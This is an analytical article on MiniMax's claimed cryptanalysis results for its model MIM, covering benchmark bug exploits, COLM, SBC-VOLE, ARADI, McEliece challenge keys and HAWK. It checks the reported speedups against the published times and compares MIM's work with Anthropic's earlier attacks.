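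For new schemes, Saarinen now recommends writing both a slow, readable program that follows the paper directly and a fast one. Both must produce the same test results. With help from AI models, each of three recent schemes took one to two weeks, and Saarinen estimates that the work would have taken five times as long without that help. Comparing the programs exposes many departures from the specification, but the tests must also include invalid inputs, because a verifier that accepts too much may give the same results as a correct one on every valid input.

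### How CryptanalysisBench counts code flaws

*CryptanalysisBench* treats design flaws and specification gaps as findings about the scheme, but says that wins from bugs "break a codebase, not the primitive." All these wins still count towards a model's score, so two models with the same total may have found very different kinds of flaws.

The researchers deliberately left the bugs in place. They argue that correcting and rechecking every scheme would be too much work for a benchmark of this size, and that each correction would create a version different from the one cryptographers published and evaluated. Instead, they read the record of each successful run and note when the attack depends on a bug.

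The July models had exploited bugs similar to those MIM exploited. In EMBLEM, a post-quantum candidate, a sampling routine returned an uninitialised value and filled a public matrix with zeros. In Twister, a SHA-3 candidate, the code mixed up bits and words, which are larger units, and skipped parts of the message. The researchers do not consider these exploits trivial, because the model has to follow the scheme's logic and find the one error that matters for security.

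Even so, exploiting bugs is often the easier way to break a scheme. Of the nine Tier 1 schemes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke, just over half fell to genuine cryptanalysis, compared with about four-fifths for the much stronger Mythos 5. Four of the 24 Tier 1 schemes that all five main models broke had errors in their code. On the full-strength Tier 2 schemes, however, even the best models relied mainly on bugs. A long list of code flaws is therefore good evidence that MIM can review cryptographic software, but it does not show how well the model handles the mathematics.

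None of MIM's ten schemes is among the ten that the July models broke in their two-hour runs by exploiting bugs. This is unsurprising, because MiniMax lists only flaws it considers unreported. At least 20 of the 135 Tier 2 schemes, or 15 per cent, therefore had security-relevant errors in their reference code. The true share is probably higher, since the models were searching for one winning attack per scheme and did not have to list every bug they found.

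## Attacks on recent peer-reviewed designs: COLM, SBC-VOLE and ARADI

For the second group of results, MiniMax's researchers chose the targets themselves rather than taking them from a benchmark. Press reports name the authenticated cipher COLM, the signature scheme SBC-VOLE and the block cipher ARADI.

COLM and SBC-VOLE both come with a security proof. Such a proof shows that anyone who could break the scheme could also break one of its components, such as AES, or solve a problem that mathematicians believe to be hard. If someone breaks the scheme while the component is still secure or the problem is still hard, then either the proof contains a mistake or the attacker did something it does not cover. ARADI, like most block ciphers, has no such proof and has to earn trust by surviving attacks.

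### COLM

COLM is a merger of two entries to CAESAR, an international competition for authenticated ciphers that academic cryptographers ran from 2014 to 2019. In its final portfolio, the committee recommended ciphers for three uses. COLM is the second choice for "defence in depth", behind Deoxys-II. Ciphers for this use should keep protecting data even when someone uses them incorrectly, typically by repeating a nonce, a number that is supposed to be different for every message.

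COLM splits a message into 128-bit blocks. It encrypts each block with AES, mixes the result with a value computed from the earlier blocks, and encrypts it again. To make the tag, it adds up all the message blocks and puts the sum through the same steps. If an attacker changes part of the ciphertext, the decrypted blocks should be garbled and their sum should no longer match the tag.

Faisal reports that MIM forged authenticated ciphertexts for COLM with two encryption queries. In an encryption query, the attacker chooses a message and the key holder returns its ciphertext and tag. To forge, the attacker must then produce a different ciphertext that the recipient will accept. An attacker may be able to make such queries in practice because real systems often encrypt data that outsiders supply. For example, a server that encrypts uploaded files answers a query with every upload if the attacker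 can also see the stored result.

A toy example shows how much two queries can reveal. Suppose a bank computes the tag for each payment by multiplying the amount by one secret number and adding another. An attacker gets the bank to process a payment of 3 and sees the tag 25, then a payment of 5 and sees the tag 39. The tag rose by 14 while the amount rose by 2, so the multiplier is 7 and the added number is 4. The attacker can now compute the tag for any other amount, such as 74 for a payment of 10. COLM's tags were not supposed to be predictable in this way.

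COLM's claimed security limit is far higher. In a cipher with 128-bit blocks, two internal values will probably coincide after about 2⁶⁴ blocks, by the same pair-counting argument that applies to hash collisions. Security proofs for such designs normally cover only up to that amount of data, about 295 million terabytes, and so does COLM's. Below the limit, an attacker's chance of success grows roughly with the square of the number of blocks, divided by 2¹²⁸. Two one-megabyte messages contain 2¹⁷ blocks together, so the proof would allow a forgery with a probability of about 2⁻⁹⁴.

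A reliable forgery after two queries of ordinary length therefore contradicts the proof, unless the attack relies on something the proof leaves out. Repeating a nonce would not be enough to explain the contradiction, since COLM is meant to stay secure when nonces repeat. Users also could not protect themselves by changing keys more often, the usual advice for a cipher that weakens as it processes more data, because the attack would need only two messages.

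An authenticated cipher built from AES can be broken because of a flaw in how it combines AES calls, even if AES itself has no weakness. This happened to OCB2, which appeared in 2004 with a security proof and later became an international standard. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed that the proof had a gap and that an attacker could forge a message after a single encryption query. The closely related designs OCB1 and OCB3 did not have the flaw. A break of COLM would likewise be compatible with MiniMax's statement that AES is unaffected.

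How serious the forgery is also depends on what the attacker can make the message say. *Plaintext recovery and tag guessing attacks on authenticated encryption algorithm COLM*, an earlier analysis, distinguishes between three goals:

- imitating the encryption process, which lets the attacker forge any chosen message (a universal forgery);
- imitating the decryption process, which reveals other people's messages;
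- finding the valid tag for a given ciphertext.

A universal forgery could replace one payment order with another. A weaker forgery might pass the tag check but decrypt to random characters, which the receiving program would probably reject. Faisal does not specify which kind MIM achieved and gives no running time. Either kind would violate COLM's integrity guarantee, which covers every new ciphertext, even one that decrypts to nonsense.

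COLM had been under scrutiny the longest of the three targets, with several years of competition and more than seven years in the portfolio. If the attack holds against the design as specified, it is the most surprising result in this group. It would have little practical effect because no major internet protocol depends on COLM.

### SBC-VOLE

*VOLE-in-the-Head Signatures from Subfield Bilinear Collisions* (Huth and Joux, 2025) introduced SBC-VOLE, a post-quantum signature scheme, at ASIACRYPT, one of the main annual cryptography conferences. The scheme targets 128-bit security, meaning that an attack should take about 2¹²⁸ steps.

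The public key consists of two lists of numbers. Here is a miniature version:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First list | 3 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Second list | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The private key is two groups of positions that have the same ratio between their sum in the first list and their sum in the second. Positions 1 and 3 add up to 8 in the first list and 4 in the second, and positions 2 and 4 add up to 10 and 5, so both ratios are 2. With four positions, anyone can find the groups by trial and error. In SBC-VOLE, each list has 130 entries of 257 bits, the arithmetic is done in a finite field, and it takes 256 bits to write down the two groups.

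To sign, the key holder proves knowledge of the groups without revealing them. The proof uses straight lines like those in the bank example, where two points revealed the secret multiplier but one would not have. If the verifier knows only that the line has the value 25 at 3, the multiplier could be 7 with a starting value of 4, 8 with a starting value of 1, or 6 with a starting value of 7. In SBC-VOLE, the signer hides each part of the secret as the slope of such a line, and the verifier sees one point on it.

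The verifier can still check the ratio condition by combining these points. Multiplying two lines normally produces a curve with a squared term. Huth and Joux arrange the calculation so that if the signer's groups have equal ratios, the squared terms cancel and leave another straight line. The signer has to announce that line in advance, and the verifier checks that the combined point lies on it. A cheat who doesn't know the groups is left with a curve, which meets the announced line in at most two places. The version with the shortest signatures has 2¹³⁰ possible checking points, so the cheat succeeds with probability about 2⁻¹²⁹.

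A signature has to work without a live verifier, so the signer computes the checking point from a hash. This is safe only if everything the signer might want to adjust is fixed before the point becomes known. Schemes in this family enforce that order with commitments, which are hashes that the signer can't later match to a different value. The signer derives the random parts of the lines from trees of random values. The version with the shortest signatures uses ten trees, each with 8,192 end points (leaves). The verifier eventually sees all but one leaf of each tree.

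Huth and Joux simplified this machinery to suit their problem. Their shortest signature is 2,642 bytes, about 30 per cent smaller than in their 2024 scheme, and signing takes 2.2 milliseconds instead of 19.7. One simplification was unsafe. Kim, Lee and Son (2025) describe a forgery attack on SBC-VOLE in *Shorter VOLE-in-the-Head-based Signatures from Vector Semi-Commitment*, and trace it to the use of a single global commitment in place of separate commitments to the leaves. The calculation of a cheat's chances assumes that the signer is bound to the trees, but the global commitment does not bind the signer tightly enough. Kim and colleagues last revised their paper on 15 September 2026, two months before MiniMax's release, so SBC-VOLE was already broken as a signature scheme when MiniMax published its own attack.

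Faisal describes MIM's result as a key recovery, which would be stronger than forging signatures without the key. It may also exploit a different flaw. A weak commitment helps a dishonest signer cheat, but it doesn't necessarily reveal an honest signer's secret. An attacker has to extract that secret from the signatures, the public key or both.

If the signatures leak, the fault lies in the part of the scheme that is supposed to hide the secret. There, Huth and Joux use a random value to mask one number that the signer sends. Without the mask, that number would reveal one of the two secret groups. A leak would mean that the signature scheme needs repair, but the underlying problem would be as hard as before.

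Recovering the key from the public lists alone would be far more serious, because it would mean solving the equal-ratio problem itself, which would also break the 2024 scheme based on it. Briaud and Neveu (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of the Subfield Bilinear Collision Problem*, improved the known attacks on this problem in May but did not endanger the proposed parameters. They expect a fuller analysis to reduce the required computation further. They also linked the problem to rank decoding, the problem behind LOCKER and ROLLO-I, for which MIM had found methods that need much less computation at some parameter sizes. This link makes the possibility worth checking, but it is not evidence that MIM recovered the key this way. In their reports, Faisal and TechNode do not explain where the key came from, how many signatures the attacker needs or how long the attack takes.

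MIM attacked SBC-VOLE less than a year after its conference. 高 presents designs from leading conferences as the highest standard of current work, which gives the review process too much credit. Reviewers have a few months to judge a long proof among many other submissions. The conference also gave the SBC-VOLE code a "Functional" badge, which means only that the program runs as described.

### ARADI before MIM

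Patricia Greene, Mark Motley and Bryan Weeks of the US National Security Agency published ARADI, a block cipher for encrypting computer memory, in August 2024. A processor has to wait for the cipher whenever it fetches encrypted data, so ARADI needs above all to be fast. It has 128-bit blocks, a 256-bit key and 16 rounds.

ARADI's designers released it with little security analysis and no explanation of how they chose its components. According to *Oracle-Based Multistep Strategy for Solving Polynomial Systems over Finite Fields* (La Scala and Tiwari, 2025), one of the earliest responses questioned whether ARADI had any practical advantage over existing lightweight ciphers. The same response identified a flaw in LLAMA, the authenticated encryption method that came with ARADI, and the designers acknowledged it. The flaw was in how LLAMA handled starting values of different lengths, and it did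 not break ARADI.

ARADI uses Toffoli gates for the step in each round that goes beyond simple addition. A Toffoli gate flips one bit when two other bits are both 1. These gates need few hardware resources, but analysts found that patterns survive several rounds of them. One simple pattern is a sum that always comes to zero. Suppose a weak cipher combines two message bits *a* and *b* with a key bit *k* and outputs *a* + *b* + *k* without carrying. For the four possible messages, the outputs are *k*, 1 + *k*, 1 + *k* and *k*, which add up to 0 whatever the key is.

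An attacker can use such a pattern by collecting the outputs after one more round, guessing part of that round's key and undoing the round. The right guess gives a sum of zero, and most wrong guesses do not. Extending a pattern by one round usually requires a much larger set of messages. La Scala and Tiwari cite a pattern over 7 rounds of ARADI that needs 2¹²⁴ messages, one sixteenth of all possible blocks. Later work showed that the gates let an attacker extend any pattern of this type by one round without additional messages.

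Bellini, Formenti and colleagues published the first comprehensive analysis, *CLAASPing ARADI*, which included an attack that recovers the key from 11 rounds by tracing differences between messages. It needs 2¹²⁶ messages and 2²⁵² steps, only 16 times fewer steps than trying every key. Mandal, Mondal and colleagues (2025) later corrected mistakes in this attack and extended it to 12 rounds. Dunkelman and Ghosh (2025) also reached 12 rounds in *Improved Key-recovery Attacks on ARADI*. They described this as an advance of two rounds, so they evidently did not count the flawed 11-round attack. In October 2025, Ghosh, Michel and Naya-Plasencia reached 14 rounds in *Differential-MITM Attack on 14-round ARADI* by tracing differences and combining this with calculations that start at both ends of the cipher and meet in the middle.

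### What MIM added, and the full-round attack

These attacks are all theoretical, but MIM's main result is a practical attack. According to 高, it recovers the full 256-bit key of 8-round ARADI in as little as 2.4 seconds on one processor core, using previously unnoticed mathematical regularities in the cipher's published parameters. 高 writes that earlier researchers had managed at most 5 rounds. This can be true only of practical attacks, and the same qualification applies to MiniMax's statement that it raised the highest number of rounds attacked on a recent block cipher.

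| Attack | Rounds (of 16) | Published cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best practical attack before MIM | 5 | Practical |
| MIM | 8 | 2.4 seconds on one core at best |
| Bellini and colleagues | 11 | 2²⁵² steps, later corrected |
| Dunkelman and Ghosh | 12 | Theoretical |
| Mandal and colleagues | 12 | Theoretical |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 14 | Theoretical |
| La Scala and Tiwari | 16 | About 2²⁵¹ systems of equations |

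The number of messages the 8-round attack needs is not stated, but the running time of 2.4 seconds suggests an upper limit. A core at three billion cycles per second completes about 2³³ cycles in that time. Even if it handled one block per cycle, which is optimistic, it could process no more than 2³³ blocks. Unless the timing excludes an earlier stage that does a large part of the work, the attack needs far less data than the 2¹²⁴ messages of the 7-round pattern.

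MIM also set new theoretical records on 9 to 12 rounds, according to 高. Since Ghosh and colleagues had already attacked 14 rounds, these records must be for efficiency, not for the number of rounds attacked. The jump from seconds at 8 rounds to infeasible at 9 is less surprising given earlier results, in which the best attack on 10 rounds took 2¹⁷⁷ steps and the best on 11 took 2²⁵², or 2⁷⁵ times as many.

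La Scala and Tiwari report an attack on all 16 rounds, which seems to make an 8-round record pointless. They describe the whole cipher as a system of equations whose unknowns are the 256 key bits and the values inside each round. As with LOCKER, the equations contain products of unknowns and are too hard to solve directly, so the attacker guesses some of the key bits, puts them into the equations and runs a solver on what remains. If the system is still too hard, the attacker guesses one more bit and tries again.

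In the experiments, the solver succeeded in 99.98 per cent of cases once 251 key bits had been guessed, and the other 0.02 per cent needed 252. With only 250 bits, the solver's fast setting no longer worked. An attacker would have to run the solver for up to about 2²⁵¹ guesses, which would take around 10⁵⁰ years on a machine that solved a billion billion such systems per second.

The attack may be no faster than guessing. After fixing 251 of the 256 key bits, an attacker has only 32 keys left to try, which a computer can do in a tiny fraction of a second. The algebraic method saves time only if it can solve a system covering all 16 rounds faster than that, which is very unlikely. La Scala and Tiwari compare their method with a standard one that always guesses 252 bits, and by that measure it roughly halves the work. Their result is useful for understanding the structure of ARADI's equations,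 which stay unusually simple, but it does not bring anyone closer to recovering a real key.

The two results are therefore compatible. La Scala and Tiwari's attack covers the full cipher but needs more resources than anyone could ever have, while MIM's covers half of the rounds and needs almost none. MIM's attack is better evidence of how quickly ARADI scrambles data in practice. The 14-round attack is more useful for judging the full cipher's remaining theoretical margin, which is only two rounds.

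Nobody has recovered a key from the full 16 rounds of ARADI in practice, and outsiders can establish that without the NSA's help. A senior cryptographer whom 高 consulted was too cautious on this point in saying that nobody can yet judge whether ARADI is completely broken, because the NSA has not published the reasons for its parameters. Those reasons matter for judging whether the designers knew how slowly their cipher mixes and accepted a thin margin in return for speed. Adding rounds would be the obvious remedy, but every extra round makes the processor wait longer for its memory, and the NSA designed ARADI to avoid that delay.

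## Timed challenges: McEliece and HAWK keys

In the third group of results, MIM mostly improved on attacks that already worked. 高 says MIM made existing attacks on the TII McEliece challenge and the signature scheme HAWK much faster. Reporters focused on a speedup of 43,400 times, but that figure does not follow from the running times they printed beside it.

### How McEliece hides a message

The McEliece system relies on error-correcting codes, which add extra bits to a message so that the recipient can repair damage. The simplest code repeats every bit three times. Suppose a key's owner assigns the first bit of a message to positions 1, 4 and 6 of a six-bit string, and the second to positions 2, 3 and 5. The message 10 becomes 100101. The sender deliberately flips one bit, say the second, and transmits 110101. The owner takes the most common value in each group. Positions 1, 4 and 6 hold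 1, 1 and 1, and positions 2, 3 and 5 hold 1, 0 and 0, so the message is 10.

The public key is a table that senders use to encode messages. In this example it would reveal the layout, because the columns for positions 1, 4 and 6 would be identical. McEliece instead uses binary Goppa codes, whose tables look random to anyone without the private key. The private key consists of a polynomial and an ordered list of numbers, which the owner uses together to correct errors quickly. A key's size is given by *n*, the length of the encoded message in bits, and *t*, which is both the number of bits the sender flips and the degree of the secret polynomial.

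An attacker can try to read a single message by treating the table as random and searching for the flipped bits, using a family of methods called information-set decoding. Recovering the key is more valuable, but the attacker has to find the structure hidden in the table, usually by solving a large system of equations. At realistic sizes, this has always been much harder than reading one message.

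Classic McEliece, the version submitted to NIST's post-quantum competition, adds protection against attackers who send altered ciphertexts. It hashes the secret error pattern to make a session key, and the recipient encrypts again after decrypting to check that the result matches the ciphertext (cr.yp.to blog, 2025).

### The TII challenge

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research centre in Abu Dhabi, opened its McEliece challenge in May 2023 to find out how hard the underlying problems are, including some that cryptographers had studied less. TII advertised $75,000 in prizes in *The TII McEliece Challenges*. The contest had closed long before MIM's attempt, and TII paid out $22,000, according to its *TII McEliece Encryption Challenges Winners Announced* (2024).

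MIM worked on the key-recovery instances, in which the attacker gets a public key and has to find the private one. These keys are much smaller than those proposed for real use and have a different shape. The table below uses sizes from the Classic McEliece Team's *Notes on recent speculation that a mceliece348864 key-recovery attack uses only 2^610* (2026). The code rate is the share of the *n* bits that carries the message. The public-key sizes follow from *n* and *t*, assuming the key is stored in its most compact form.

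| Key | *n* | *t* | Code rate | Public key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TII instance labelled 248 bits | 482 | 7 | 87% | 3.3 kB |
| TII instance labelled 252 bits | 1,008 | 11 | 89% | 12.3 kB |
| Example in McEliece's original paper | 1,024 | 50 | 51% | 32.8 kB |
| Largest solved key in a separate 2019 challenge series | 1,409 | 26 | 80% | 40.1 kB |
| Smallest Classic McEliece key | 3,488 | 64 | 78% | 261 kB |

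A proportionally scaled-down version of Classic McEliece with *n* = 482 would have *t* = 11, not 7. A small *t* leaves few possible polynomials, about 2⁶⁰ for the TII instance compared with about 2⁷⁶² for the smallest Classic McEliece key. Algebraic attacks also work best at high code rates. Since 2010, cryptographers have been able to efficiently distinguish Goppa-code tables from random ones at very high rates. For *n* = 1,008, the method starts to work at a rate of about 92 per cent, just above that of the TII instance.

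Daniel Bernstein, one of the designers of Classic McEliece, raised these objections the day after TII announced the challenge. He also doubted the security labels, which seemed to assume that an attacker must handle each possible set of numbers in the private key separately. A count supports this reading. The smaller instance has about 2¹⁶¹ possible sets and 2⁶⁰ possible polynomials. If each combination takes 482³ (about 2²⁷) steps to test, the total is 2²⁴⁸, which matches the label exactly. But this is the work needed to try every key, which an algebraic attack avoids. TII conceded in June 2023 that its estimates might not capture the difficulty precisely, but it kept the labels.

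Four French cryptographers broke this instance before MiniMax's release. In *A Heuristic Subexponential Attack on the McEliece Cryptosystem* (2026), Briaud, Lemoine and colleagues recovered keys for TII instances labelled from 83 to 248 bits. The largest took 64,000 seconds (nearly 18 hours) and more than 700 gigabytes of memory.

The Classic McEliece Team replied that decoding software from 2008 can read a message encrypted at that size in 0.17 seconds on one core. Assuming that the attack ran on the same 72-core machine as related work, the team calculated that recovering the key took 30 million times as much computation as reading one message. Recovering the key could still save computation for someone with more than 30 million messages to read, but the ratio gets much worse for the attacker as keys grow. The team is defending its own design, but it published the commands so that anyone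 can repeat the 0.17-second test.

### Ninety-four private keys

MIM recovered 94 private keys from the TII challenge, 55 of which had no earlier published solution. Others had already solved the remaining 39 instances, which allows a direct comparison of speed.

高 attributes the improvement to two steps. MIM first found mathematical properties of the keys that made the system of equations up to 6.59 times smaller, then tuned the code closely to modern processors. If 高's figure refers to the system's width, the smaller system alone could make elimination up to 6.59³, or about 286, times faster. The mathematical properties would be the more valuable part of the work, because other researchers could use them in their own solvers on any machine.

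The 55 new solutions are an advance on these instances, but a label of 200 bits or more does not indicate how hard an instance was to solve. Neither 高 nor TechNode gives the sizes of the 94 keys, so it is unclear how far MIM got in the challenge.

### The figure of 43,400

21世纪经济报道 reports that MIM took 1.80 to 5.36 seconds on a single 64-core server, compared with 9.20 hours for the earlier solver. It says MiniMax calculated the speedup as 6,180 to 43,400 times.

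The lower figure is easy to reproduce. Nine hours and twelve minutes is 33,120 seconds, and dividing by 5.36 gives 6,179. But dividing by MIM's fastest time, 1.80 seconds, gives only 18,400. A ratio of 43,400 would require the earlier solver to have taken 21.7 hours, or MIM to have finished in 0.76 seconds.

| Earlier solver | MIM | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 9.20 hours | 5.36 seconds | 6,179 |
| 9.20 hours | 1.80 seconds | 18,400 |
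| 21.7 hours (hypothetical) | 1.80 seconds | 43,400 |
| 9.20 hours | 0.76 seconds (hypothetical) | 43,400 |

The most likely explanation is that MiniMax compared several instances, each with its own earlier time, and that reporters paired the largest ratio with times from other instances. 高 and Faisal both attach 43,400 to the 9.2-hour run, which is impossible with a time of 1.8 seconds. No press report names the instance or the earlier time that would give 43,400. The attack by Briaud and colleagues does not give 43,400 either, since 64,000 seconds divided by 1.80 is about 35,600. The largest speedup that the published times support is therefore 18,400.

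The reports also differ on who ran the earlier solver. 21世纪经济报道 and Faisal say the 9.20-hour run used an Anthropic multi-GPU cluster. 高 calls the time the best record published at a leading cryptography conference, TechNode refers only to "existing implementations", and the introduction to MiniMax's post mentions "prior state-of-the-art solvers". The first two accounts could both be true if Anthropic's researchers presented the work at a conference. Anthropic's July post on its cryptographic research lists attacks on several ciphers and hash functions but none on McEliece, so the run would have to come from other work. The cluster was probably Anthropic's, because two reports say so and describe the hardware, but they may share a source, and neither names a paper in which readers could check the time.

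Hardware probably does not explain MIM's lead, since a cluster of GPUs can normally do this kind of arithmetic faster than a single server. MIM's fastest run used 64 cores for 1.80 seconds, equivalent to less than two minutes on one core.

### From challenge keys to real ones

A speedup on a small key matters little for a large one unless the attack's running time grows slowly with key size. Briaud and colleagues estimated that their method would need up to about 2⁶¹⁰ operations against the smallest Classic McEliece key, and stated that it does not break real parameters. Even if it ran 43,400 times faster, it would still need up to about 2⁵⁹⁵ operations. Guessing the 256-bit seed from which the program generates the private key would take at most 2²⁵⁶ attempts, and reading a single message by information-set decoding takes about 2¹⁵⁰ operations, both of which are infeasible.

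This calculation assumes that MIM's improvement is a constant factor. A method whose running time grows more slowly with key size would gain more on larger keys. Timing MIM on a series of faithfully scaled-down keys could show whether it is such a method. *Solving the length-1347 McEliece challenge* (2023) describes one such series, which Julien Lavauzelle, Matthieu Lequesne and Nicolas Aragon created in 2019, with lengths from 20 up to those in real use. Solvers reached length 1,284 in 2022, 1,347 in 2023 and 1,409 by June 2026. The Classic McEliece Team argues that it should be possible to demonstrate any competitive new attack on these keys. However, solving these challenges means recovering a message rather than a key, so a program that recovers keys starts at a disadvantage.

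Cryptographers have mistaken a success on a toy McEliece key for a break of the system before. In 1991, a paper at the Eurocrypt conference claimed to break keys with *n* = 1,024 in about 60 hours on an IBM PC, and reported a demonstration during the event. The demonstration had used *n* = 63 and *t* = 5, and six years later the cryptographer Thomas Berson wrote that it "was only a toy".

Doubts about real keys grew in 2026 for reasons unrelated to the TII records. In August, Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues (2026), in *Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem*, presented a way to tell McEliece public keys from random tables. Its running time grows more slowly than exponentially. Telling a key from random data does not reveal the private key, and a growth rate alone does not give the number of steps at a particular size. For *n* = 3,488, a running time of *n* to the power log₂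 *n* is about 2¹³⁸ steps, and doubling the exponent makes it 2²⁷⁷, but both fit the same growth-rate formula.

Ivezic (2026) reported in *Classic McEliece* that by October, researchers' estimates of the computation needed for key recovery had fallen below the scheme's claimed security level. There was still no practical attack, but Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) advised against new deployments. This was a reversal, since Fraunhofer AISEC's *Developments in PQC* lists three of the larger Classic McEliece parameter sets among the key-exchange methods recommended in Germany. The designers' June comparison therefore no longer reflects the best key-recovery attack. BSI gave this advice seven weeks before MiniMax's release, and the case for it does not depend on how quickly anyone can solve a TII instance.

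### HAWK and Anthropic's attack

HAWK is a signature scheme that its designers withdrew from NIST's competition in July 2026. Its security depends on the difficulty of the lattice isomorphism problem, which is to find the hidden alignment between a disguised grid and an ordinary one. The secret key is a set of arrows that generate the grid. The public key gives only the arrows' lengths and the angles between them.

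For example, the arrows (2, 1) and (1, 1) on squared paper have squared lengths 2² + 1² = 5 and 1² + 1² = 2. Multiplying matching coordinates and adding gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, which together with the lengths fixes the angle between the arrows. The public key is then 5, 2 and 3. An attacker looking for whole-number arrows that fit these values might find (1, 2) and (1, 1), a mirror image of the original pair. This pair is an equivalent key, which in HAWK can sign messages just as well as the original. With two arrows the search takes moments, but the grid in HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for use, has 1,024 dimensions.

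*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis) describes the attack that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found under a researcher's direction. The coordinates in a real HAWK key are polynomials, and the attack uses a symmetry that flips the sign of every odd-power term, turning 3 + 5*x* + 2*x*² into 3 − 5*x* + 2*x*². Earlier attacks on this kind of problem used a different symmetry.

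Flipping the signs in the secret key gives a second key. The attacker cannot see either key, but the matrix that converts one into the other is among the shortest vectors of a new lattice that anyone can compute from the public key. This lattice has half as many dimensions as the original and is so close to an ordinary grid that a known algorithm can find its shortest vectors by solving even smaller problems, in 257 dimensions for HAWK-512. The attacker can then use an existing method by Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles to turn the conversion matrix into an equivalent secret key. Van Gent and Pulles had shown in 2025 that an additional symmetry would weaken HAWK, but not whether an attacker could find one.

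The attack lowers the estimated number of operations needed to recover a key from 2¹⁵⁰ to at most 2¹⁰⁸ for HAWK-512, and from 2²⁸⁸ to at most 2¹⁸² for HAWK-1024. Both attacks are still infeasible in practice. Anthropic calculated that HAWK would need keys twice as large to regain its intended security, which would remove much of its appeal as a compact scheme.

Straznickas and Weis attacked keys up to HAWK-256, a version that the designers included as a challenge, and did not attempt HAWK-512. Anthropic puts the complexity of the HAWK-256 attack at 2³⁸, down from 2⁶⁴. The program recovered the secret keys for two HAWK-256 public keys, and every attempt succeeded.

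### Comparing the two HAWK programs

The Hacker News (2026) gives the expected running time of Anthropic's program as three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Faisal reports that MIM recovered an equivalent private key in 30 minutes on a single core. By the clock, MIM's program is 7.4 times faster. In core-hours, the number of cores multiplied by the running time, the difference is much larger:

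- Anthropic: 96 cores × 3.7 hours = 355 core-hours
- MIM: 1 core × 0.5 hours = 0.5 core-hours

That is a ratio of about 710, if both programs attacked the same size of key. Faisal compares the two times without giving the key size that MIM attacked. MIM almost certainly did not attack HAWK-512. A core running at three billion cycles per second completes about 2⁴² cycles in half an hour, while even the most optimistic estimate by Straznickas and Weis for HAWK-512 is about 2⁸¹ operations.

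It is harder to rule out that the key was smaller than HAWK-256. Anthropic's program breaks test keys half the size of HAWK-256 in 8.6 minutes on one core, so breaking a key of that size in 30 minutes would be no improvement. Faisal's comparison most naturally refers to HAWK-256, but the factor of 710 depends on that reading.

Comparing core-hours also favours the program that runs on one core. Spreading a calculation over 96 cores rarely makes it 96 times faster, because the cores have to exchange data and compete for memory, so Anthropic's program might need fewer than 355 hours on a single core. But it also benefited from its server's processors, which had special circuits for multiplying matrices that the program used for the longest stage of the attack. Faisal does not specify which processor MIM used.

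If the sizes do match, MIM substantially improved the attack, but the larger versions of HAWK are still out of reach. Straznickas and Weis estimate that a single search for a shortest vector takes 2³⁴ times as much computation for HAWK-512 as for HAWK-256, whereas a 710-fold improvement is less than 2¹⁰.

### Running time and discovery time

21世纪经济报道 quotes a popular summary of the McEliece result, "forty thousand times faster than Claude". Whether or not the arithmetic is right, this phrase mixes up an attack program with the model that helped write it. The program runs without any model, and its speed depends on the method, the code and the hardware.

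An attack's running time doesn't show how long a model needed to find it. The 60 hours of work behind the HAWK attack, including development and verification, were sixteen times as long as one run of the finished program. The press reports give no such figure for MIM's work on HAWK or McEliece.

MIM also started later. Anthropic had published its paper and program four months before MiniMax's release, so anyone working on HAWK afterwards knew which symmetry to use and had working code to improve. Anthropic's researchers wanted to show that the attack worked, and a few hours on one server was fast enough for that. A 710-fold improvement would be good evidence that MIM can optimise a known attack, but it would not show that MIM could have found the symmetry.

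The published times are incomplete even as a comparison of programs. Many of these attacks involve random choices, so their running time varies between runs. The Classic McEliece Team's 0.17 seconds is an average of 100 runs, and the time for Anthropic's HAWK program is an expected value. 高 describes MIM's 1.8 seconds as its fastest result. If that was the fastest of several runs on one key, the typical speedup is below 18,400.

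## What the model did and what people did

Anyone can check a collision or a recovered key, but the check doesn't show who found it. The only evidence of how MIM and MiniMax's researchers divided the work is the company's own account. According to TechNode, MiniMax said that the findings came primarily from the model and that the research team organised and verified them. "Primarily" means that people may have supplied some of the ideas, but the statement does not identify which ones.

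### From target to write-up

The table combines that statement with what MiniMax writes in the overview of its post and in its account of the benchmark runs.

| Stage | MIM | MiniMax's researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Not stated | Chose Tier 2 of the benchmark, then recent designs |
| Finding the weakness | Identified design flaws and bugs | Not stated |
| Deriving the attack | Turned theoretical attacks into practical ones | Not stated |
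| Writing the code | Repaired reference code and built attacks | Not stated |
| Running the attack | Found collisions, recovered keys and forged signatures | Not stated |
| Checking the result | Not stated | Verified the findings |
| Writing it up | Not stated | Organised the findings |

People chose at least the first two groups of targets. "We evaluated MIM on Tier 2," MiniMax writes, and "we extended our scope" to recent papers and competition winners. 高 calls Anthropic's Claude a semi-autonomous assistant because people still had to set its direction, but the same was true of MIM. People can also pass on useful knowledge through their choice of target, as they did with HAWK. 凤凰网's *又一国产模型官宣，AI开始走进科学发现的核心地带* (2026), a report from the technology desk of the Chinese portal Phoenix, confirms that MIM's work on HAWK built on Anthropic's research.

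MiniMax credits the model with finding the weaknesses. For SBC-VOLE, 凤凰网 reports that MIM found a problem in the mechanism that shortens the signatures and recovered keys for six parameter sets and two versions of the code. This suggests that the flaw is in the signature scheme and that the equal-ratio problem underneath it has not been broken. If the attack works on both versions, a coding error in one of them is a less likely explanation.

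The overview of MiniMax's post is less clear about MIM's role in this second group, the peer-reviewed designs, than in the other two. MIM is the subject of the sentences on competition candidates and public challenges, but for the peer-reviewed designs MiniMax writes that "we" achieve the forgeries and key recoveries. This may only be loose wording.

In the benchmark runs, the agent wrote the winning code, because the rules require it to write the attack script itself. No such rule is known for the other two groups. For example, a researcher could have suggested the processor-level tuning of the McEliece solver, and MiniMax's statement that the findings came "primarily" from the model would still be true.

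### Anthropic's account of HAWK

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) covers the same stages in far more detail. Like MiniMax's release, it is a company's account of its own model, but Anthropic published some of the prompts and reasoning with it.

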